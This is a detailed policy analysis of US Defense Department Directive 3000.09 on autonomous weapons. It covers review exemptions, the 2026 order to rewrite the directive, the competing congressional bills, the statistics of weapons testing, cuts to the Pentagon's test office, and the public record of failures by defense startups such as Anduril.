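| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished their review |

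All three must agree, so any one can block a weapon. A working group helps them and, if a military service asks, advises whether a weapon needs the review. Its members must be government employees or serving officers, so company representatives cannot join.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or always require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. When the Pentagon reissued it, Michael Horowitz told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A drone that finds and attacks its own targets with nobody watching can enter service if the officials approve it.

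The directive also does not require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon official who told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon.

### The exemptions

Four groups of weapons can skip the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
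- supervised autonomous weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the targets are objects. A gun on an uncrewed boat could qualify if it selects incoming drones as targets, but not if it selects swimmers. A gun that selects swimmers would need approval from senior officials, who would be free to grant it.

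A drone with both kinds of mode is harder to classify. The directive's main text requires senior approval for weapons with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes", but its flow chart lets a weapon skip review if it is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. Suppose a company sells a drone whose autonomous mode is switched off but still in the code. A cautious official would send it for review because the mode exists. An official in a hurry could cite the flow chart and record that nobody intends to use the mode. Combatant commanders would still need approval to switch it on later, but troops would already have a weapon with an autonomous mode that no senior official had examined and that could be turned on with a few keystrokes.

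The Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to require officials to document each exemption before development and again before fielding. The initial classification is very important because the three senior officials see only the weapons submitted to them, and the people who classify a weapon may work in the program that would buy it.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including unguided munitions, cyber weapons and mines. This gives some support to Palmer Luckey's complaint about mines. A drone that tries to distinguish a tank from a school bus may need six signatures under the directive, while a mine that cannot distinguish them needs none. Other US policies restrict mines, but the contrast suggests that the directive was written mainly to address the risk that machines would choose targets badly.

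### A drone that arrives finished

The directive applies to the Pentagon's own offices and forces. A company spending its investors' money doesn't need to ask the three officials before designing a weapon, though other laws still apply.

Even inside the government, the first senior review comes fairly late, when a weapon is about to enter formal development. For a major weapon, that stage begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product for service. For smaller programs, it begins after a preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology and reduced the main technical risks. Before then, officials can pay for research and try out prototypes without senior approval. Tests, exercises and experiments also don't count as fielding.

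Leaving early research alone makes sense because nobody can judge how well operators will supervise a drone that exists only as a sketch, and a laboratory may need to build a bad design to learn that it is bad. But the timing is based on the assumption that the Pentagon will develop the weapon itself.

The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. If the Army buys a finished drone, there may be no formal development to review, so senior officials would review the drone only once, when the Army wants to give it to troops.

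The startups' business model can therefore remove one of the two checks without any change to the rule. This is probably unintended, since the directive takes its stages from the ordinary purchasing system. Officials can still refuse to field the drone, but objecting is harder at a late stage.

Wood and Hamilton describe a similar problem with software. Small changes to the training data can alter how a model behaves, and testing one version may take longer than producing the next. If review begins only when the weapon is ready to deploy, any defect found may require expensive changes to every version built on it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, where engineers could consult them throughout development.

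The proposal would help a company that wants to get human control right. But the company would decide whether to take the advice, so an adviser could do little if managers ignored it. Advisers who spent years in one firm's offices might also come to share its view of what is reasonable. The officials who later decide whether to approve the weapon would need to judge it independently, or the early advice could amount to approval in advance.

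### Software changes and urgent need

An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. If a company adds supply trucks to the target list of a drone approved for hunting radar vehicles, that is probably a substantial change. It is less clear whether a new image-recognition model for the same radar vehicles would be. The directive sets no percentage or test score for deciding, and a firm that updates its software every week would benefit from a narrow reading of "substantially".

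In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but only at the request of one of the officials who would normally conduct it. The directive's requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The waiver has no expiry date, and the directive does not require officials to hold the missed review later.

A startup might offer a base under drone attack an unproven interceptor that also finds and attacks the drones' launch crews. The waiver would let the base receive the weapon quickly. If the emergency ended after three months, the interceptor could remain in service even though the three officials had never considered whether it should select people as targets.

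Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. If officials have never rejected a weapon, the review may be ineffective, or the services may not submit weapons they expect officials to reject. Publishing the number of submissions, approvals and waivers would help distinguish these possibilities without revealing what any weapon does.

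### What changed in 2023

Ashton Carter issued the original directive in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Three years later, as secretary, he opened the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, so his rule on autonomy was already in place when startups began to benefit from that office.

The Pentagon kept the core of the policy when it reissued the directive in January 2023. It attributed the update to new technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Horowitz called the edits "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" in a briefing quoted by Breaking Defense.

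Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS thought the new procedures mattered. He told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version required a review but didn't make clear whom to approach or how to start one. The 2023 version explained the process. This could help companies even though the directive's standard stayed the same, because an official who doesn't know how to start a review may avoid buying the weapon.

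The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to intervention by a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow a program to take the operator's place.

Two other edits affect the startups' products more directly. The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons that defended staffed bases and crewed platforms. The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which helps anyone who sells drone boats that have to defend themselves. It also dropped the 2012 sentence requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not pick new targets if they lost their communications link. The practical effect may be small, because a drone that could do this would now count as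 autonomous and need senior approval, but a plain design rule was easier for a company's engineers to follow.

None of these edits defined "appropriate," an omission Human Rights Watch has criticized. The Pentagon says the term has to be flexible. But it could publish examples of suitable supervision for different weapons without adopting a single standard for all of them, so the need for flexibility does not explain why it hasn't.

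Breaking Defense quoted another critic, who objected that Directive 3000.09 "does nothing to curb proliferation". This is nearly right, because the directive puts foreign sales through the department's existing export procedures and adds no special limit on autonomous weapons. A company such as Shield AI, which earns much of its revenue abroad, therefore deals with a separate set of officials when it exports, and the directive doesn't specify for them how much human control a foreign buyer must keep.

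### The order to rewrite it

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) covers the directive in a single paragraph, Section 3(a), which gives the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update it and requires a yearly review to keep up with changes in AI. No update was public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the only version outsiders can read. Wood and Hamilton still treated that text as the policy in force almost three weeks after the deadline.

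Section 3(a) gives little detail about what the update will contain. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI. That policy could support either looser or stricter rules.

Officials who want looser rules can cite the memorandum's instruction to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its criticism of earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". They could easily call a second senior review bureaucratic, particularly if the first one found nothing wrong.

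Officials who want stricter rules can cite the memorandum's requirement that AI be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this is stricter than the current directive's requirements for a weapon out of radio contact, since nobody can monitor a drone whose radio link is jammed. The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind, and the Pentagon could argue that limits programmed before launch are enough.

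The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". Its emphasis on the chain of command may come from another dispute. In January, according to Liang, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI. In February and March, the Pentagon fought Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons. A rule that AI must respect the chain of command is a natural response to a supplier that tries to set its own limits, but it has much less bearing on whether an officer should approve each target.

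Annual reviews could matter more than the first update. More than ten years passed between the first two versions, so a group that lost an argument in 2012 had to wait that long to try again. With annual reviews, companies with permanent staff in Washington can raise the same objection every year. Campaigners can too, but they have less money to do it. The reviews may also create difficulties for some startups, because a drone that takes three years to design could be subject to three versions of the rule before it is finished.

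### Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a hurried rewrite.

Gallego's (2026) argument is mainly about American power. He warns that an autonomous weapon could kill US troops, allied soldiers or civilians in a country that hosts American forces. The host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary that understood this would have a reason to cause such an accident by tricking a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

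For example, an enemy agent might place a cheap radar transmitter beside a market in an allied country. If an American drone hunting for radars attacked the market, the enemy would lose only a transmitter, but the United States might lose an air base in that country. This could happen even if the drone worked exactly as its designers intended, so a commander would have good reason to want somebody to look at the picture before it attacked.

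Gallego asked Hegseth six questions and gave him two weeks to answer. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat to its bases, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office buying drones in large numbers, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also asked about friendly fire that results from software recommending targets, which the directive may not cover.

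In the letter, Gallego slightly overstates the existing protection by saying the directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination". The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions off, but it does not guarantee that a person can recall every weapon in flight.

Gallego had not seen a draft either, so he was objecting to what a rushed update might contain. His worry is strongest if the Pentagon shortens testing, because testing should show officials whether an enemy can fool the drone. An update that only set a deadline for the three officials to read the test results could save time with little loss of safety. Gallego told NOTUS that he wanted the department to think "in a very constructive and deliberative manner" first, which would still allow considerable reform.

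### The Senate's version

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules in its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Liang traces most of the language to a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted that language into the committee's basic text, along with large parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

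| | 2023 directive | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Supervision | Not required if senior officials approve the weapon | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Stopping an attack | The weapon stops or asks for input if it can't stay within its commander's limits | Operators must have a way to intervene or terminate, with fail-safes that enable manual control |
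| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and data | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic |
| Accidents | Monitoring after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate |
| Who can change it | The Pentagon | Congress |

The last row may be the most important. A deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 directive, and a successor could sign a new one to replace it. If Congress put the review process into law, the Pentagon could not drop it in an annual update.

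The bill would also cover some early development work that the directive does not. According to PolicyRisk, which publishes summaries of legislation, its requirements for testing and human oversight would apply before prototyping as well as before formal development and fielding. They still might not cover a prototype that a company built entirely with private money, since the Pentagon can't supervise a project it doesn't know about. Coverage would depend largely on whether an official who tries out such a drone counts as having begun a prototype.

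Kelly's provision aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). "Ultimate human responsibility" is weaker than it sounds, because an officer can be responsible for an attack without having been able to prevent it, as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while the captain sleeps. Luckey, who opposes a general rule against machines pulling the trigger, also wants a person to take responsibility. The requirements for supervision and termination would give the phrase some force.

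They could also cause the hardest argument. If an operator must be able to supervise and stop a weapon throughout an attack, a drone that loses its radio link could not legally continue on its own. A strict reading might even prohibit fire-and-forget missiles, which American forces have used for decades. If the operator only has to be able to stop the weapon while the link works, the bill would permit most of what the startups sell. The committee probably intended something closer to the permissive reading, because the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

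The rule on records would be easier to apply, at least to logs of who ordered what. Lattice already records who created a task. "Logic" is harder to record, because nobody can give a short chain of reasons why a neural network marked one truck and ignored another. An investigator could still learn a great deal from the image, the confidence score and the software version. According to its summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee would also make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, which could help officials obtain records that a company considers proprietary.

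An incident repository might do more for safety than any of the definitions. If an operator has to stop a drone from attacking an ambulance during an exercise, the army currently has a reason to keep quiet about it. Collected reports could show that the same mistake had happened with drones from three different companies. The repository would work only if units trusted that reporting a near miss wouldn't end somebody's career.

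Liang notes that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Under the committee's text, AI could help decide which silo to aim at, but not whether to launch.

### What had survived by December

The House Armed Services Committee's bill would tell the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it would set fewer specific requirements and defer more to the department. The bill became H.R. 8800. The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* links to a tracker of the amendments that members proposed on the House floor.

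Congress had apparently not published a compromise between the two versions by early December. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill, still referred to the NDAA by its Senate number, S. 4784. It is too early to tell which rules on supervision, termination, records and incidents will become law. If negotiators choose the House approach, most of the decisions will return to the officials rewriting the directive.

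Congress has regulated military AI before, though mostly in other ways. The previous year's NDAA contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Many were meant to speed up adoption. Others dealt with governance, and one created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI.

### Doctrine can move without the directive

Much of what an operator does comes from doctrine, the military's agreed way of fighting, and from the training and procedures that put it into practice. The directive makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for joint doctrine on autonomous weapons. Before a weapon is fielded, the three officials must check that doctrine and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment.

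Suppose officials approve a drone on the understanding that a crew of three will control ten of them, with one person assigned only to check targets. Two years later, the service is short of people and rewrites its procedures so that one operator controls all ten. Because the algorithms and targets are the same, an official could argue that none of the changes listed in the directive has occurred, even though the crew no longer has a person assigned only to check targets. The service can change its doctrine even more freely for software that recommends targets, because that software may not count as a weapon.

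The new Autonomous Warfare Command will probably influence these procedures early. The memo that Vincent obtained set a December 4 deadline for instructing the services to create career fields and ratings for robotics. The people who write the training for those careers could decide whether operators are judged more on catching the software's mistakes or on keeping the most drones busy.

The memo says the command's mission includes delivering "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention human judgment. The omission may mean little, because the existing directive still applies to the command's weapons. But the statement is a reasonable guide to what officers there will expect their superiors to praise.

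### Who pressed for what

Democratic senators introduced the Senate's rules as bills, and Republicans accepted much of the text. Liang attributes the senators' interest partly to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. The startups' requests are much less clear. The manifestos from Anduril and Palantir's Shyam Sankar don't propose amending the directive, and Brandon Tseng of Shield AI endorsed its standard in 2023. The companies may have asked for more in private, so it is unknown whether any of them sought a particular change in 2023 or 2026.

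The 2023 exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed craft is the closest match between the text and a startup's interest. Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats, would gain from it. But Saronic was founded only in 2022, and the military already had uncrewed craft to protect. Without a draft or letter connecting a company to the exemption, the services' own needs are the simpler explanation.

The firms had better access for the 2026 order, through former employees in government and investors who had advised the president, although Marc Andreessen and Theo Wold joined the Defense Policy Board only after Trump had signed the order. The memorandum's attack on bureaucracy also resembles what the companies had argued for years, but the resemblance is too general to prove much. Demands to cut red tape are common, and Hegseth and Trump had their own reasons for wanting speed and had already ordered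 faster purchasing in 2025.

Competition with China and the war in Ukraine are rival explanations for changes to the rules. Both pressures have a longer history and would exist even if Anduril had never been founded. The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior military and defense leaders have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The White House memorandum also says that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Wood and Hamilton say American reviews now seem slow because forces in Ukraine adapt software in days.

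The companies may have strengthened officials' objections to the review. An official who hears about Chinese drones from both an intelligence briefing and a startup's founder may not know which one made the review seem intolerable. Such influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

The updated directive could provide better evidence of the firms' influence, if the Pentagon publishes it. A deadline for senior reviews would be weak evidence, because nearly everyone who dislikes delay would want one. An exemption for drones that select new targets only after losing their link would be stronger evidence, since it would suit firms whose main selling point is that their software keeps working under jamming. A researcher would still need the drafts to trace where the exemption came from, because an officer who had seen drones crash in an exercise might have written the same one.

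## Testing standards and the firms' record in tests and combat

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon depend on test results to know what it will do. Older weapons are easier to test because they behave more predictably and their designs change slowly. The startups run trials constantly, and several of their products have failed in public. The best-known failures involved flight, steering or communications, not software choosing the wrong target.

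### What a test has to show

Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The Department of Defense defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, decoys, coding errors and operators' mistakes, so a company can't excuse a bad result by blaming the operator. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no number and leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

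A shell's range changes smoothly with temperature, so engineers who fire it at 0 and 40 degrees can estimate its range at 20. They can't rely on this kind of estimate for software that has learned to recognize trucks from photographs. The software may do well in summer fields and in deep snow but fail in melting snow, when the ground is patchy, and its designers may not know beforehand which differences matter.

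Anduril had a similar problem with navigation. It sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, and they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a person with direct knowledge who said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans.

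An enemy also looks for whatever the testers missed. Suppose one paint pattern in a thousand causes a drone to misclassify a missile launcher as a farm tractor. Trials with randomly chosen patterns would probably miss it. An enemy who discovered the pattern would paint every launcher that way, and the drone's failure rate would rise from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent. Testing should therefore include deliberate attempts to fool the weapon as well as ordinary trials.

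### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a drone has a probability p of attacking the wrong target in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When testers see no errors in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that would give such a run a 5 percent chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

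The table's last column applies each bound to 13,000 attacks, the number of targets US forces struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. People approved those targets, so the figures only illustrate the scale.

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the wrong-target rate | Wrong targets in 13,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |

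If a weapon makes one error during testing, testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to show that its error rate is below 1 percent. Even a drone with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, would make at least one error in 78 percent of 300-trial tests. An official who wants to avoid rejecting good weapons therefore has to pay for more trials.

The trials also need to include wrong targets and vary in their conditions. A drone that finds the only tank in an empty desert has not shown that it can avoid wrong targets. If testers fly ten runs past the same truck on the same afternoon, all ten may succeed or fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, 300 runs in groups of ten provide only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

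Testers can run 3,000 trials without destroying 3,000 drones. They can mount the drone's camera and software on an aircraft, fly it past a mix of military and civilian vehicles many times a day, and record what the software would have attacked. This would test target recognition quite well, but it would not test the whole weapon, including its final dive and how its operator acts under pressure.

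### What a monthly update does to the evidence

Suppose a company completes 300 clean trials every month and updates its targeting software every month. After a year it has 3,600 clean trials. If every trial counts toward the latest version, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.08 percent. If only the latest month's trials count, the bound is still 1 percent, as it was after the first month. To show an error rate below 0.1 percent for each version separately, the company would need 3,000 trials a month, or about 100 a day.

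Earlier trials usually keep some, but not all, of their value after a software update. A fix to the battery display, for example, gives no reason to discard earlier results on target recognition. Testers might decide that each update halves the value of all earlier trials. With 300 trials per version, the evidence then approaches the equivalent of 600 trials (300 + 150 + 75 and so on) but never exceeds it, so the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below 0.5 percent. The choice of one half is hard to justify, because a small change to training data can have large effects.

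Engineers can keep more of their earlier test evidence valid by separating the target-recognition software from the rest of the system and changing it rarely. They can also run thousands of recorded images through each new version overnight and investigate every case where the result changes. Replaying images is inexpensive and catches many accidental changes, but only in conditions already recorded.

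The directive requires the military to check that changes made after a weapon's first operational tests have not weakened critical safety features, using simulation where feasible. A new "operating state", such as a mode in which the drone searches without a radio link, needs its own tests. A change to how the weapon moves between states, for instance from tracking a target to attacking it, may require repeating the operational tests of the whole system. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram the software quickly to correct unintended behavior, but frequent reprogramming will make earlier test results less useful.

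### Constant trials and independent tests

Anduril says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. In its response to the critical press reports of 2025, the company conceded that "we do fail … a lot" (summarized in Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). It said that in one trial, engineers found a software fault that made the Altius drone's launch tube recoil dangerously. By its account, they paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and Altius flew successfully two days later.

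This method is very good at finding faults while they are still easy to correct. Madeline Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's Shyam Sankar, argues that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield. The method also suits a war in which the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks. Anduril says it has kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously, at its own expense, to monitor and update its drones. A year-long formal test could produce precise results for a version that is no longer in use.

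Finding and fixing faults does not show how many remain. Suppose a company flies 1,200 trials, fixes every fault it finds and produces 40 versions. The final version may have flown only 30 times. If all 30 flights went well, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Similarly, a million simulated runs without a failure set a tight upper limit on the failure rate in simulation, but that limit is misleading if the battlefield contains something nobody thought to simulate, such as an ambulance.

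Independent operational testing is meant to measure the performance troops will get from a weapon. Testers with no stake in the sale decide in advance how many trials to run and what counts as success, and ordinary soldiers operate the weapon in realistic conditions. Without a plan set in advance, a seller can repeat a trial and show only the best result. For example, a drone that works half the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five demonstrations.

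The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees weapons testing. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an automated antiaircraft gun, failed tests embarrassingly, according to a *Fact Sheet* from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after the Army ran unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley fighting vehicle survived attack.

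In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, said the Pentagon's testing office was needed "to keep people honest". The military services run most of the tests themselves, but their managers want the programs to succeed. LaPlante doubted that a service's own testers would always have the influence to get a problem fixed. Frank Kendall, another former purchasing chief, found the office valuable but "burdensome", and thought reducing its scope might make some sense.

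The two methods work well together. A company can crash drones every week to find faults, and an independent team can then measure each major version before troops receive it. GAO recommended something similar in December 2025, when it found that the Pentagon's policies for most weapons spending largely did not require testers to be involved early. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to a letter from legislators that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published.

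### The cuts at the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support within a week. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he did so because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of the best weapons, and because the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

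Sources disagree about the office's size before it shrank in June 2025. A defense official told Military Times (2025) that it had 94 staff, including 82 civilians. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions, while the positions in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. Vacancies may explain part of the difference. By GAO's table, the civilian total fell from 89 to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026. Cyber testing then had 9 of its original 10 positions, while land warfare had 5 of 19.

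The number of weapons programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The staff cuts don't explain the whole decline, because some programs had finished testing and others had been canceled or merged. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programs to oversee, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. They also feared that the services could use the fast "middle tier" route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Defense News reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs in February 2026.

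GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the cuts will send soldiers into combat with equipment nobody has properly checked. That may happen, depending on how well the services test without the office's oversight.

The office's reorganization may weaken the testing of autonomous weapons more than that of most other weapons. The directive's testing requirements apply whether or not the office oversees a particular weapon, but the office is supposed to develop the standards for operational tests of autonomy. It also directs what data the services collect after those tests and what extra testing a new operating state needs. Every software update adds to this work. The reorganization eliminated the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and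 emerging technologies, which presumably would have done some of it.

Congress tried to protect the Pentagon's test office. Capaccio reported in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that legislators expressed strong support for it in a statement accompanying the 2026 defense spending bill. The statement was not legally binding, but funding for operational test and evaluation fell only slightly, from $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 to $336.1 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

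For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $112.4 million for the test office, a cut of two-thirds. The request is about 0.2 percent of the $54.6 billion sought for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, though this comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance because the services have their own testing budgets. But Liang notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would make the shrinking office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an adapting enemy.

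By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter to Hegseth. These reports had allowed outsiders to compare how major weapons from different companies performed.

### The public record of failures

Most of the reported failures happened in 2025 and involved Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, and *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025) summarizes it. Reuters reported on the Navy's drone boats in August. In October, Reuters (2025) reported on an Army memo that called a battlefield network from Anduril and Palantir "very high risk". TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), a news summary, includes Palmer Luckey's answer about a fire.

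| Date | System | What happened | Source | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Anduril Ghost | Struggled against jamming in Ukraine | Reuters | Everyone had problems; a redesigned model followed |
| 2024 | Anduril Altius | Ukraine's security service stopped using it | Loizos | Early jamming led the company to reassess its designs |
| January 2025 | Anduril Ghost X | Spun and crashed near soldiers in Germany | Reuters | A rotor problem, since fixed |
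| May 2025 | Drone boats running Anduril's Lattice | More than a dozen stopped during a Navy exercise | Loizos | A software fault, since fixed |
| Mid-2025 | BlackSea drone boat | Accelerated under tow and capsized the support boat | Reuters | No comment |
| July 2025 | Saronic and BlackSea drone boats | One stalled and the other hit it | Reuters | No comment from either |
| Summer 2025 | Anduril Fury aircraft | Engine damage in a ground test | Loizos | Failures are part of development |
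| August 2025 | Anduril Anvil drone interceptor | Fire during a test | Loizos | It burned a tiny fraction of the test site |
| Reported October 2025 | Anduril and Palantir battlefield network | Army memo warned of security risks | Reuters | Anduril said engineers fixed the flaws within weeks |
| November 2025 | Anduril Altius | Two crashed in Air Force tests in Florida | Reuters | Isolated examples among hundreds of tests |

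Shield AI and Helsing don't appear in the table, but their drones may still have had problems. A company can also appear more often because it runs more tests or gets more press coverage.

The Navy exercise in May was probably the most serious of these incidents for autonomy. The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when many of them rejected their instructions and automatically idled. Crews towed them to shore overnight, until nine the next morning. Four sailors wrote that if nobody corrected the software immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

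Stopping is often the right response when a machine receives instructions it can't use, and it is much better than attacking something at random. But a stopped boat is a hazard to other vessels, as in the July collision. Stopping may therefore be unsafe when thirty boats operate together, even if it is safe for one, and testers can discover this only by running all thirty at once.

The captain of the capsized boat fell into the water and declined medical attention after his rescue. Both BlackSea accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters. The causes included poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. A military that buys the hull from one company and the autonomy from another can change suppliers more easily, but it must test every combination it intends to use.

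Other incidents have little to do with autonomy. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* mentions that the damage to Fury's engine involved a nail, and Wired's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* describes an engineer who burned his hand while assembling an igniter. These incidents may show how carefully a company manufactures its products, but they are not evidence that its software would misidentify a target.

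### Successes, and the missing totals

Several of the same products have done well. Anduril says one Army brigade flew Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties and that 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. An Army spokesman told Reuters that Ghost X performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold. Britain's defense ministry said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with its newer Altius drones. On the day of the Air Force demonstration in November, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million.

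The Navy used Lattice to command teams of uncrewed vehicles in a 2024 exercise, Defense Daily reported. An Anduril press release published in Seapower in July 2026, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*, said Lattice repeatedly passed the track of a mock underwater intruder to a human operator within seconds. In February 2026, Anduril's Fury aircraft switched between Anduril's software and Shield AI's in midair.

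The Navy has since used BlackSea boats of the type involved in the July collision to train American and NATO crews, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). One sailor said it could be hard to tell an attack drone from a fishing boat in the heat of the moment. Testers could give software and sailors this task and compare the results, the kind of comparison Keith Dear proposed to the House of Lords committee.

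The reported successes and failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the companies don't publish the totals. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no details of the results, and Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. If the two November crashes were the only ones in 300 comparable flights, the crash rate would be 0.7 percent, with an upper bound of about 2 percent, but the crashes would be alarming if those were the only two flights that month. Anduril's claim that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" with Ghost X is also hard to assess without knowing what the company measured.

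A crash rate would not settle the question of human control. A drone that crashes in a field may harm nobody, while one that flies perfectly and destroys an ambulance would count as a success in a table of flight hours. For a company that wants officials to let its software choose targets, the relevant figures are how many civilian objects the software encountered in trials and how many it would have attacked.

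### Are the established contractors any better?

Established contractors have had similar problems. After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The camera system that crews use to refuel other aircraft from Boeing's KC-46 tanker needed a substantial redesign.

The startups' defenders cite older programs that succeeded after early failures. In 1957 the Thor missile exploded inches above its launch pad, and the CIA's Corona spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned film. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, notes that these programs then helped the United States gain an advantage in the Cold War. The examples show that a program can recover from early failures, but they include only programs that eventually worked. The Sergeant York also failed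 early tests, and the Pentagon canceled it in 1985. An official therefore can't judge from two drone crashes whether a program will succeed.

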